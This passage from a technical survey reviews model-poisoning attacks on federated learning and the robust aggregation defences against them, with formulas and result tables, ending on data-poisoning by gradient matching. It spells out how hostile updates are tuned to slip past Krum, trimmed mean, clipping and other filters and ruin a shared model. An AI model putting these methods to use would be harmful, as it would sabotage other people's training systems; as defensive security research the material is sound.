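Fang and colleagues trained with 100 participants, 20 of them hostile, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They gave the server the exact number of attackers, which favors the defense. The table shows test accuracy for neural networks that classify either handwritten digits or tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. In the false-label attack, hostile participants give their data false labels and then train honestly.

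| Task and rule | No attack (%) | False labels (%) | Partial knowledge (%) | Full knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 89 | 90 | 25 | 23 |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 94 | 93 | 86 | 77 |
| Digits, median | 94 | 84 | 72 | 68 |
| Tissue, Krum | 71 | 57 | 27 | 19 |
| Tissue, trimmed mean | 83 | 63 | 31 | 31 |
| Tissue, median | 83 | 83 | 43 | 37 |

Krum again performed worst on both tasks. An operator watching the training error would have seen nothing unusual, because the error kept falling until the model converged.

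The attacks took effect only when the attacker controlled more than about 10 to 15% of participants, and they lost most of their effect when the attacker guessed the wrong averaging rule. In a test with logistic regression on digits, the attack built for Krum raised Krum's error from 14% to 70% but raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%. The attack built for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

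### A general form, and an attacker who doesn't know the rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), put these attacks into one form. Every hostile participant sends

$$x=\mu+\gamma p,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the honest contributions the attacker knows, $p$ is a direction fixed in advance, and $\gamma$ is a multiplier to be found. *A Little Is Enough* has this form too, with the standard deviations as $p$ and a formula for the multiplier. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replace the formula with a search. Against Krum, they look for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects a hostile vector. Against Multi-Krum, all the hostile vectors must get into the selected set, and against the trimmed mean and the median the search simply maximises the bias. Fang and colleagues' search for Krum stops at the first value that works, which can be little more than half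 the largest one. The newer search goes back up in ever smaller steps until it finds the limit.

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can't run it. But robust rules tend to reject vectors that lie far from the others, so the attacker can go as far out as the honest vectors themselves do. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give two versions of this limit, where the indices run over the honest contributions:

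$$\text{min-max:}\quad \max_i\|x-x_i\|\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|$$

$$\text{min-sum:}\quad \sum_i\|x-x_i\|^2\;\le\;\max_i\sum_j\|x_i-x_j\|^2$$

Under min-max, the hostile vector may lie no farther from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors lie from each other. Under min-sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest vectors may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest vector. For any $x$, this sum equals the number of honest vectors times $\|x-\mu\|^2$, plus a constant, where $\mu$ is the average of the honest vectors. Min-sum therefore allows the hostile vector to lie at most as far from $\mu$ as the farthest honest vector does.

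The four honest contributions in the earlier example have an average of (3, 2). The two most distant, (5, 4) and (1, 0), are 5.66 apart, and each is 2.83 from the average. If the attacker lowers both coordinates of the average equally and sends $(3-t,\,2-t)$, the farthest honest vector is (5, 4), at a distance of $\sqrt2\,(2+t)$. Min-max requires this distance to be at most 5.66, so $t$ can be at most 2. Min-sum requires the distance from the average, $\sqrt2\,t$, to be at most 2.83, which gives the same limit. In both cases, the attacker using the largest allowed $t$ sends (1, 0), an exact copy of an honest vector, as in the mimic attack.

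| Rule | Bias, *A Little Is Enough* with $z=1$ | Bias, min-max or min-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Krum | 2.24 | 2.83 |

The two limits differ in directions where honest vectors vary little. If the attacker raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by the same amount, min-max allows (6, −1), which is 4.24 from the average, while min-sum allows only (5, 0), which is 2.83 from it. The standard deviation in this direction is 1, so the min-max vector is more than four standard deviations from the average and still passes a test based on distances.

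With a million coordinates of independent noise, both limits allow a total shift of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, or 1σ in every coordinate. For 10 attackers among 50 participants, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives only 0.47σ per coordinate. This gap accounts for much of the difference between the attacks in the experiments.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, each holding 1,000 images. The attacker controlled 20% of the participants. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for AlexNet, an older image network. The attacker knows both the averaging rule and every honest update in the first two attack columns, and neither in the last three.

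| Rule | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Fang and colleagues | Fitted to the rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 43.6 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

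The fitted attack reduced Krum's accuracy to 9.9%, no better than random guessing, even when only 5% of participants were hostile. Attacks that didn't require knowing the rule were surprisingly close to the fitted attack in effect. Against every rule except Krum, the better of two such attacks, min-max and min-sum, did at least 84% as much damage as the fitted attack with full knowledge.

The choice of direction mattered as much as the multiplier. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, lowering each parameter in proportion to its spread across honest participants reduced accuracy by 36.8 points, while pushing directly against the honest average reduced it by 14.2. Against Krum on MNIST, pushing directly against the honest average increased accuracy by 4.7 points. An attacker with 20 machines can find a good direction by simulating a federation of 20 honest and four hostile participants and trying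 each direction there. The directions ranked in the same order in these simulations as in the real attack.

Direction probably also explains why the attack of Fang and colleagues did so much less damage to the trimmed mean than the fitted attack. In a single round, their attack holds each coordinate back as much as any hostile values can, by sending values beyond every honest one. But it reverses its push whenever the honest update changes sign, so pushes from different rounds partly cancel. The fitted attack's best direction on CIFAR-10 lowers every parameter in every round. Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because the fitted attack also did far more damage on a set of shopping records, where its best direction opposed the honest average. *PoisonedFL* (2024) nevertheless treats inconsistency between rounds as a general weakness of attacks optimised one round at a time.

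Fang and colleagues had also deliberately given their participants dissimilar data, which makes honest updates spread out. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr mostly used similar data, and all the attacks they compared grew stronger as the data became less similar.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

Nearly all these results assume that the attacker controls a fifth of the participants. Later in 2021, the two researchers who wrote *Manipulating the Byzantine* and two from Google (Shejwalkar et al.) argued that this assumption makes the results irrelevant to the largest systems. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of participants for data attacks and 0.01% for vector attacks. The limit for vector attacks is lower because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it.

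They took these figures from surveys and discussions with specialists, and support them with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and modify them, rent a large undetected network of hacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then need engineers to keep the hostile code working as the target app changed. Anyone with that much access to other people's phones could earn more by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit percentage of devices, but could probably tamper with the server as well.

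To test what such small fractions of hostile devices can do, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 selected in each round. They also designed a stronger vector attack. The hostile device trains the model to raise the loss, scales the resulting update to the typical length of an honest one, and then searches for the multiplier that does the most damage under the server's rule. The plain average places no limits on updates, so the attacker sends an enormous vector.

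| Plain average | No attack (%) | Data attack, 0.1% hostile (%) | Vector attack, 0.01% hostile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper gives inconsistent losses for the handwriting task. Its introduction gives the figures in the table, 2 points for the data attack and 10 for the vector attack, but its results section gives about 5 and 2.

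The figures in the vector-attack column are also less reassuring than they look, because they are the highest accuracy the model reached at any time during training. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that under the plain average a single hostile update stops all further learning. When 0.01% of participants are hostile and the server picks 50 per round, it picks an attacker about once in 200 rounds. The figures therefore mainly show how much the model had learned before the first hostile update. An operator who saved earlier versions could go back to the best one, but couldn't improve it much without removing the attacker.

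The results for robust rules are stronger evidence. At these fractions, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a simple limit on the length of updates. Even with 1% of participants hostile, most reductions stayed below one point. In a test of slow poisoning, with 0.1% hostile over 5,000 rounds, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points under the length limit.

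It makes sense that a length limit is enough here, because the most that attackers can then add to the average is proportional to their share of the participants. At 0.01% they can add 2,000 times less than at 20%, and many rounds of honest training can undo it. The length limit also takes little computation. A server that receives 5,000 updates per round measures 5,000 lengths, whereas Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs. Even when 10% of participants were hostile, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than the length limit on the handwriting task.

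### Where the objection doesn't apply

The argument depends on having a great many participants, each hard to take over. In a federation of ten hospitals, one hostile hospital is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider vector attacks unrealistic there because the members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside a member's systems for a long time. They may be right, but they tested only data attacks in this setting, so they did not measure how much damage a compromised member could do. The 50-participant experiments in *Manipulating the Byzantine* suggest that the damage would be considerable.

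The argument also depends on the operator keeping out fake accounts. Fang and colleagues expected attackers to register large numbers of fake devices, which is much cheaper than hacking real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company unable to stop millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it makes account verification the main defence and the aggregation rule a backup. In a training project open to anyone with a computer, there may be no verification, and the share an attacker controls depends only on how much hardware they can rent.

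The paper covers only untargeted attacks. It notes that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, although the same method fails as an untargeted attack even when there is no defence. The rare-input backdoors of 2020 needed only 0.5 to 1% of contributions.

### Attackers who don't coordinate

Mouri and colleagues accept that running a large network of hacked devices is impractical, so they describe malware that acts on each phone independently. It spreads through an infected app or a software update, checks whether the phone takes part in federated learning, and alters the phone's model updates before the phone sends them. They point to Triada and Joker, two real families of Android malware, as evidence that such infections can spread unnoticed. The infected phones don't contact each other or receive orders, so there is no such traffic to detect and no central machine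 to shut down.

In the XFED attack (Mouri and colleagues, April 2026), each attacking device computes an honest update from its own data and adds a multiple of a predefined direction. It estimates the multiplier from the global models it has received so far. It has no access to the aggregation rule or to other devices' updates. On six datasets, XFED got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks in which the attackers cooperate. Mouri and colleagues found that a server with its own trusted data could reduce the harm, but they object that federated learning is supposed to work without the server holding any.

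The devices do share one thing, which is the code that sets their common goal. That can be enough to make their pushes add up. What they give up is the help that identical copies provide against Krum. Suppose each hostile device adds a shift of $z\sigma$ per coordinate to its own noisy update. Its distance to an honest vector is then about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d\,(2+z^2)},$$

compared with $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ between two honest vectors. The hostile vectors are now slightly farther out than honest ones, by about 6% at $z=0.5$, whereas coordinated attackers can be closer in. Real differences between users' data could easily hide 6%. When the server averages many updates, the devices' separate noise largely cancels and the common shift remains.

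XFED thus removes the need to coordinate the devices, but an attacker still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues cite 20% as the share of devices that attacks usually need, and argue that malware is a more realistic way to reach a large share than fake accounts. This answers part of Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument about cost, but it doesn't show that anyone could infect a fifth of the phones in a large system.

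### Defences tested on attacks built for other rules

If an attack works best when fitted to a rule, testing a defence only against attacks fitted to other rules leaves out the strongest attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise the designers of several robust rules for relying on very simple attacks in their tests. Fang and colleagues' own defence shows how misleading such limited testing can be. For each update, the server computes one model with the update and one without, then rejects the updates that most increase the loss on a small set of test images. On digit images with the trimmed mean, this defence cut the error under Fang and colleagues' own attack from 23% to 12%, the same as with no attack.

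Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then built an attack against this defence that needed no optimisation. All the hostile participants send enormous vectors. The robust rule inside the test removes these vectors whether or not one is missing, so leaving one out barely changes the model. The hostile updates therefore look as harmless as the honest ones, and the server accepts some of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.8% to 10.5%. The attack seems to rely on the server taking a plain average of the updates that pass, but Fang and colleagues apply the robust rule again at that stage, which should remove the enormous vectors.

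Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested their own defence more strictly. *Divide-and-conquer*, or DnC, picks a random sample of coordinates, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and removes the updates farthest out in that direction. They fitted an attack to DnC, assuming the attacker knows everything except which coordinates the server will pick. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, more than any other attack they tried on DnC but far less than the drops under the older rules. On the handwriting data, where each participant is a different writer, the same attack lowered accuracy by 78.6 points when the attacker saw all the honest updates and by 10.2 when it didn't. HiDRA, a later attack, is also fitted to its target, in this case filters that look for directions of high variance, as DnC does.

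By 2024, researchers were computing separate attacks for newer rules that clip or filter updates. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues instead designed attacks for broad types of rule. Some rules discard every update outside a hard boundary, while others have a softer boundary and give suspicious updates less weight. The attacker treats the server's last update as the centre and searches its own honest updates for one near the edge of what the rule would accept. Against a hard boundary, for example, the update must point in roughly the same direction as the centre but lie at least a minimum distance from it. The attacker then flips the signs of some entries so that the update still looks acceptable but pulls the model off course over many rounds.

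They tested the attack on 13 aggregation rules, including the plain average, with at least 1,000 participants, a tenth of whom were drawn each round. They assume that the attacker controls less than half of the participants but don't report the share they used, so the results can't settle the dispute about realistic fractions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10% under seven of the 13 rules, and to between 15 and 21% under the median, DnC and a third rule. The attack did much less damage against the backdoor defence FLAME and RoseAgg, a defence from 2024, with accuracy staying at or above 80% under both.

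The same experiments included six other attacks. FLAME kept at least 82% accuracy against six of the seven attacks, but fell to 23% against one from 2023 that changes only a few selected parameters. Multi-Krum kept 54% against the new attack but only 10% against min-max, which was five years old. DnC kept 77% against min-max and 85% against min-sum, but fell to 15% against the new attack. No rule kept more than 57% accuracy against all seven.

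## Attacks that build up over rounds or exploit differences between honest participants (2021 onwards)

Most of the robust rules described so far treat each round separately, and most of their proofs assume that honest participants are similar. Attackers can therefore build up an attack over many rounds or exploit differences between honest participants.

*A Little Is Enough* relies on small shifts that add up over rounds while honest noise partly cancels. If the attacker shifts one coordinate of the server's output by $\delta$ in every round, the total after $T$ rounds is $T\delta$, compared with about $\sigma\sqrt T$ for the noise. The two are equal when

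$$T=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

A shift of 0.1σ is too small to notice in a single round, but if it is repeated every round, the total shift equals the accumulated noise after 100 rounds. After 400 rounds, the total shift is 40σ, twice the accumulated noise of 20σ.

In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) tested whether the damage comes from shifts accumulating over rounds. They ran the *A Little Is Enough* attack against the trimmed mean but reversed the sign of the shift every other round. Training converged normally, even though each hostile vector was as far from the honest average as before. In the unmodified attack on CIFAR-10, the shifts in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

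### What a server without memory can't see

The total eventually stops growing because honest gradients cancel the shift, as in the earlier one-parameter model. If the loss is $aw^2/2$, where $a$ is its curvature, a constant bias $b$ in the server's output leaves the loss $b^2/(2a)$ above its minimum. No rule can guarantee an error much below $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ in a single round, as the example with the values 0, 9 and −9 showed. If the attacker causes an error of that size every round, the excess loss stays at about $\varepsilon\sigma^2/(2a)$.

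Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved a bound of this form for every method that ignores history, meaning that shuffling the participants' names separately in each round would not change its output. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median all ignore history in this sense.

Keeping participants' names can help the server detect an attack. Suppose 100 honest participants each send 9 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 0.9. Suppose instead that the honest participants always send 0 and about ten attackers always send 9, so the true average is 0. The server can't distinguish these cases if it ignores the names. If it keeps them, it can soon detect that the same participants send 9 every time. In the first case, the chance of a given honest participant sending 9 ten times in a row is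 one in ten billion.

The theorem requires the attackers to be the same participants throughout, since otherwise memory doesn't help and the bound applies to every method. There must also be at least $4(1+\log t)$ attackers for an attack lasting $t$ rounds, which is 23 for 100 rounds and 32 for 1,000. Most of the paper's experiments use five attackers, which is enough only for the first round. The theorem shows that at least one bad training problem exists, not that every problem is bad. The paper describes models that eventually diverge, but it proves a permanent error, which becomes very large only if the loss surface is very flat.

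### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed that each participant send a running average of its gradients, its *momentum*, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_i^{t}=\beta\,m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^{t}.$$

The latest gradient has a weight of $1-\beta$, the one before it $\beta(1-\beta)$, and so on. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance settles at

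$$\sigma^2(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.9$ the honest spread falls to $\sigma\sqrt{0.1/1.9}\approx0.23\sigma$, and with $\beta=0.99$ to 0.07σ. A constant shift doesn't shrink, because the weights add up to one. A hostile value 1σ from the average used to look ordinary, but at $\beta=0.9$ it is 4.4 standard deviations away.

An attacker can respond by measuring the new spread and shrinking the shift to match. At a fixed $\beta$, momentum therefore reduces the damage to roughly a quarter but doesn't eliminate it. To prove that the error goes to zero, Karimireddy and colleagues have to move $\beta$ closer to 1 and use smaller steps for longer planned training runs.

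They combined momentum with a new rule, *centred clipping*. The server starts from its own output in the previous round, $v$, and shortens any contribution's difference from $v$ that exceeds a radius $\tau$:

$$v\;\leftarrow\;v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\Big).$$

In this example, the honest participants send the usual vectors (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), and an attacker sends (−27, −18). If the previous output was (3, 2) and the radius is 3, none of the honest vectors needs clipping. Clipping shortens the attacker's difference from the previous output from 36 to 3, and the new output is (2.50, 1.67), a bias of 0.6. The example favors the rule because the previous output happens to equal the honest average.

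On CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, momentum improved nearly every robust rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every test. Under both 2019 attacks, centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Five participants (20%) were hostile in most tests, and 11 (44%) in the tests of inner product manipulation. These experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proof, which covers only up to 10% hostile participants. Even at 10%, the proof allows an error 20 times as large as the typical distance between two honest vectors, though Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to tighten the constants.

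An attacker can also exploit the server's use of its previous output as the centre for clipping. The server broadcasts each new model, so anyone who knows the learning rate can work out that output. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that starts from this centre and adds a shift at right angles to it, short enough to escape clipping, which limits only a vector's distance from the centre. Momentum helps the attacker because it makes the centre move slowly, so the shifts line up from round to round. In one test with $\beta=0.9$, the hostile vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the previous output, compared with 0.07 for the honest average, so selecting vectors by their similarity to that output would have favoured the hostile ones. The attack reduced accuracy by up to 33% in image tasks. It assumes that the attacker knows all the honest updates, and the researchers suggest that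 the server could defend itself by choosing the centre partly at random.

### PoisonedFL

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) designed an attack that accumulates over rounds and needs no knowledge of honest updates or the server's rule. They first measured how often an earlier attack, by Fang and colleagues, reverses the direction in which it pushes the model's coordinates. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, it reversed about 10% of coordinates from one round to the next during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model performed badly. Later it reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

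In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and never changes that choice. The resulting direction is unrelated to the task, but the attack works because a network moved far enough in a random direction predicts no better than chance.

The attacker then chooses how large to make its hostile vector. It takes the shared model's change in the last round, subtracts a rescaled copy of its own vector, and uses the remainder to estimate which coordinates honest participants change most. It gives the hostile vector the same pattern of sizes but keeps the vector's own signs. It then scales the vector to a multiple of the length of the model's last change, starting at eight times.

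To find out whether the server is filtering the hostile vectors, the attacker counts how many parameters have moved in its chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If none of the attack were getting through, about half the parameters would match by chance. When the count isn't significantly above half, the attacker cuts the multiple by 30%. The test can detect small effects in large models. With a million parameters, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 500, so a match of 50.12% is enough to pass.

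Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest participants and 240 fake ones (17% of the total), and the server selected a tenth of all participants in each round. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker saw every honest update when using min-max and none when using PoisonedFL.

| Defence | No attack (%) | Min-max (%) | PoisonedFL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Median | 66 | 45 | 10 |
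| Trimmed mean | 65 | 51 | 10 |
| Limit on length | 65 | 37 | 10 |
| FLAME | 62 | 63 | 20 |
| FLTrust (the server holds clean data) | 65 | 66 | 11 |

Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, or close to it, in 29 of 45 cases. It was weakest against FLAME on shopping records, where it raised the error only from 12% to 28%. When the number of fake participants was 5% of the number of honest ones, Multi-Krum and FLAME withstood the attack on CIFAR-10, but the other defences still failed.

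A test that counts each participant's sign changes detects this attack because the attacker's signs stay constant. But the attacker can evade the test by flipping a random 8% or so of the signs in each round, and the attack still ruins the model. Scaling the model's total change back to a normal length at the end doesn't repair it, because the direction is still wrong.

None of the experiments uses participant momentum with centred clipping, the defence designed for this problem, so the results don't show whether it would have worked. It would face a practical difficulty, because the server drew each participant only about once in ten rounds. A momentum that averages ten contributions would reach back about 100 rounds, to a model that has since changed. In an app with a million users, most phones would build up almost no history.

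The attack also needs many fake accounts, which Shejwalkar and colleagues think a competent operator would prevent. Xie and colleagues reply that one laptop can emulate many phones, but they accept that the attack is harder when the participants are a few verified banks or hospitals.

Where participants do return often, attackers can send honest updates in some rounds to earn trust and hostile ones in others. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing every participant with a few reference participants. The server has to know in advance that at least two of these are honest.

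### When honest participants differ

Averaging over time removes noise but not lasting differences between participants. Let $G^2$ be the average squared distance between each honest participant's true gradient and the honest average. Suppose that, in some coordinate, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1 and lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The total spread is $\sqrt{1+0.25}=1.12$. Momentum of 0.9 reduces it to $\sqrt{0.053+0.25}=0.55$, but no amount of momentum takes it below 0.5, so the attacker always has some spread to hide in.

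Rules that look for a typical vector can fail when honest participants differ, even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give the example of participants who alternately hold +1 and −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1. They also ran a test on MNIST with 20 honest participants, where some digits were far rarer than others and the data was divided unevenly. The model trained with the median learned only the most common digits and reached 80% accuracy, while the one trained with the plain average reached 99%.

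Their *mimic attack* deliberately worsens such an imbalance by having all the attackers copy the same honest participant in every round. With five attackers among 25 participants, the copied participant's vector makes up 24% of the plain average, compared with 5% if only the 20 honest participants were averaged. The attack affects Krum more, because Krum scores each vector by its distances to its 18 nearest neighbours, and five of the copied vector's neighbours are at distance zero.

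| MNIST accuracy under the mimic attack (%) | Similar data | Differing data | Differing data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The attack barely works when participants have similar data, because it hardly matters whose gradient gets extra weight. When their data differ, every robust rule does worse than no defence, though centred clipping loses little, probably because it keeps part of every contribution instead of picking out a typical one.

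### Mixing contributions before aggregating them

*Bucketing*, the defence in the last column, randomly sorts the participants into small groups of $s$ in each round and passes each group's average to the robust rule. Because each average mixes data from several participants, the variance between groups falls by a factor of $s$. But one attacker corrupts a whole group's average, so the share of hostile inputs to the rule can rise by the same factor. If five of 25 participants are attackers, pairing them gives 13 groups, of which up to five (38%) are hostile. Groups of three give nine groups, of which up to five are hostile, which is a majority.

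In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object that bucketing works only on average over the shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can leave the rule vulnerable. They propose *nearest-neighbour mixing*, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the robust rule.

Suppose the server receives (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3) from honest participants and (−1, −2) from the attacker. It replaces each vector with the average of that vector and its three nearest neighbours. The first, third and fourth vectors all become (3, 2), which is the honest average, and the other two become (1.5, 0.5). The median of the mixed vectors is therefore (3, 2), while the median of the originals is (2, 1).

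Mixing reduces the squared bias of Krum and both medians to at most the order of $f/n$ times the honest variance. Without mixing, Allouah and colleagues can show only that it is at most on the order of the variance itself, however few attackers there are.

But the result in this example depended on luck. The server still can't rule out that (5, 4) is the hostile vector, and if it is, the same output is wrong by 2.12.

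### An error that no rule can remove

The server could resolve such a doubt by waiting if the participants were noisy but similar, but waiting doesn't help when their data differ. In the earlier example, the ten participants had eight values of 0, one 9 and one −9. If each now trains a single parameter $w$ with a loss of $(w-x_i)^2/2$, where $x_i$ is its value, the best $w$ for the honest participants is 1 if the participant with −9 is lying and −1 if the one with 9 is. The unusual honest participant is equally unusual in every round, and the liar can be just as consistent, so the server never learns which is which. If it settles on $w = 0$, the average honest gradient there still has a length of 1.

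Karimireddy and colleagues proved the general version. Whatever the method, and however long it trains, there are cases in which

$$\lVert\text{honest gradient at the final model}\rVert^2\;\ge\;\text{constant}\cdot\varepsilon\,G^2 .$$

In the example, $G^2$ is 8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so $\varepsilon G^2$ is 0.8, compared with an actual squared gradient of 1. The bound covers methods with memory and methods that use every participant's full data in each step. Allouah and colleagues showed that gradient descent with nearest-neighbour mixing matches the bound up to a constant, so better rules can gain little under these assumptions.

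A large enough network, though, may fit every participant's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero together, so an attacker can no longer hide among their differences. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the optimum in this case, provided that honest gradients differ by only a small multiple of the average gradient's length. The allowed multiple depends on the aggregation rule. With a constant as large as the 4,000 in their proof for centred clipping, and 10% attackers, the typical difference would have to stay below 0.65% of that length. Real participants differ far more, so the theorem shows that the attack can be overcome in principle but is of little use for judging any particular federation.

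### Where geometric tests stop working

The tests in *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) show how differences between participants' data affect rules based on the geometry of updates. In the paper's defence, the server keeps its last 50 outputs, finds the main directions in which they vary, and runs Krum on the part of each update that lies along those directions. It then rejects any selected update whose remaining part is unusually large.

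The experiments used a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, some of whom had images from only a few of the ten classes. The server selected ten participants per round, two of them hostile. The accuracies are averaged over all of training, so they are lower than final accuracies.

| Rule | No attack (%) | False labels (%) | "Min-max" (%) | Attack fitted to the main directions (%) |
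|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

Krum does so badly without an attacker that attacks hardly make it worse, because it uses a single participant's update, which represents everyone's data poorly. SpectralKrum is useful against the attack in the last column, which avoids detection by staying within the main directions, but Multi-Krum does slightly better and is much faster. SpectralKrum took 1.3 seconds per round to combine the updates, and Multi-Krum took 0.008 seconds.

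Tripathi and colleagues explain that participants with false labels produce updates that stay within the ordinary directions, so the test on the remainder does not detect them. They report the same for min-max, but the formula they give for it, the honest average minus a multiple of the spread, is that of *A Little Is Enough*. Small differences in the table should be read with caution, since SpectralKrum scored higher under two of the attacks than under none. The safest conclusion is that two attackers in ten did less harm to most of these rules than the rules' own treatment of unusual honest participants.

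### Momentum methods in 2026

Defences still usually start with momentum, and now often add mixing. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, combine both with steps of a fixed length, so that a hostile vector can change the direction of a step but not its size. They prove that the gradient shrinks to a floor proportional to $G$, as expected from the lower bound.

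The experiments used MNIST with 20 participants, three of them hostile, and each participant had images of only a few digits. When the attackers sent reversed gradients, the new method reached 86% accuracy, compared with 77 to 79% for ordinary momentum with the same mixing and robust rules. It had no clear advantage when the attackers used false labels. Momentum between 0.9 and 0.99 worked better than any lower value. In tests under attack on a small language model with 0.4 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, models trained with the new method usually predicted the next character at least as well as those trained with the alternatives.

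The attacks that Bolatov and colleagues tested are fairly mild. In the one they call "Mimic", the attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send the honest average multiplied by −2, which is closer to inner product manipulation than to copying an honest participant. The experiments don't include PoisonedFL or the attack on the centre of clipping, the strongest known attacks on methods with memory.

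Some new defences still don't address differences between participants' data. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* proposes a rule called CRAFT, which roughly matched or beat the best of six older rules when nine of 25 participants were attackers. CRAFT relies on honest updates forming one compact group, and the tests gave every participant similar data.

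## Whether poisoned data can do what poisoned vectors do (2022 onwards)

Companies train most neural networks on their own computers, where an outsider can supply examples but not vectors. A hostile vector can therefore enter the average only if it is the gradient of an example the company would accept.

With simple models, this hardly limits the attacker. A linear regression model predicts $w\cdot x$ for an example with features $x$ and label $y$. With the usual squared loss, the gradient is the error times the features, $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. Hoang (2024) notes in *The poison of dimensionality* that an attacker who wants the gradient $g$ can submit the features $x=g$ with the label $y=w\cdot g-1$. The error is then 1, so the gradient is $g$. In an earlier example, the attacker had to send (−19, −18) to pull the average of ten vectors to (−1, 0). If the current parameters are (1, 1), an example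 with features (−19, −18) and label −38 produces that vector.

An operator can block this by accepting only ordinary feature values, and neural networks restrict the attacker further. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Even a small network for such images may have 1.6 million parameters, so a single image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible gradients. An attacker with 521 images can choose as many numbers as the network has parameters, but the limits on pixel values still prevent the attacker from producing many averages.

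### Gradient matching

An attacker with a narrow goal needs only a gradient that points in roughly the right direction. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants a security scanner to classify one piece of luggage as safe. Adding a picture of the luggage labelled "safe" to the training data would work, but a human checker would notice the false label. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures of other objects, so that training on them has nearly the same effect.

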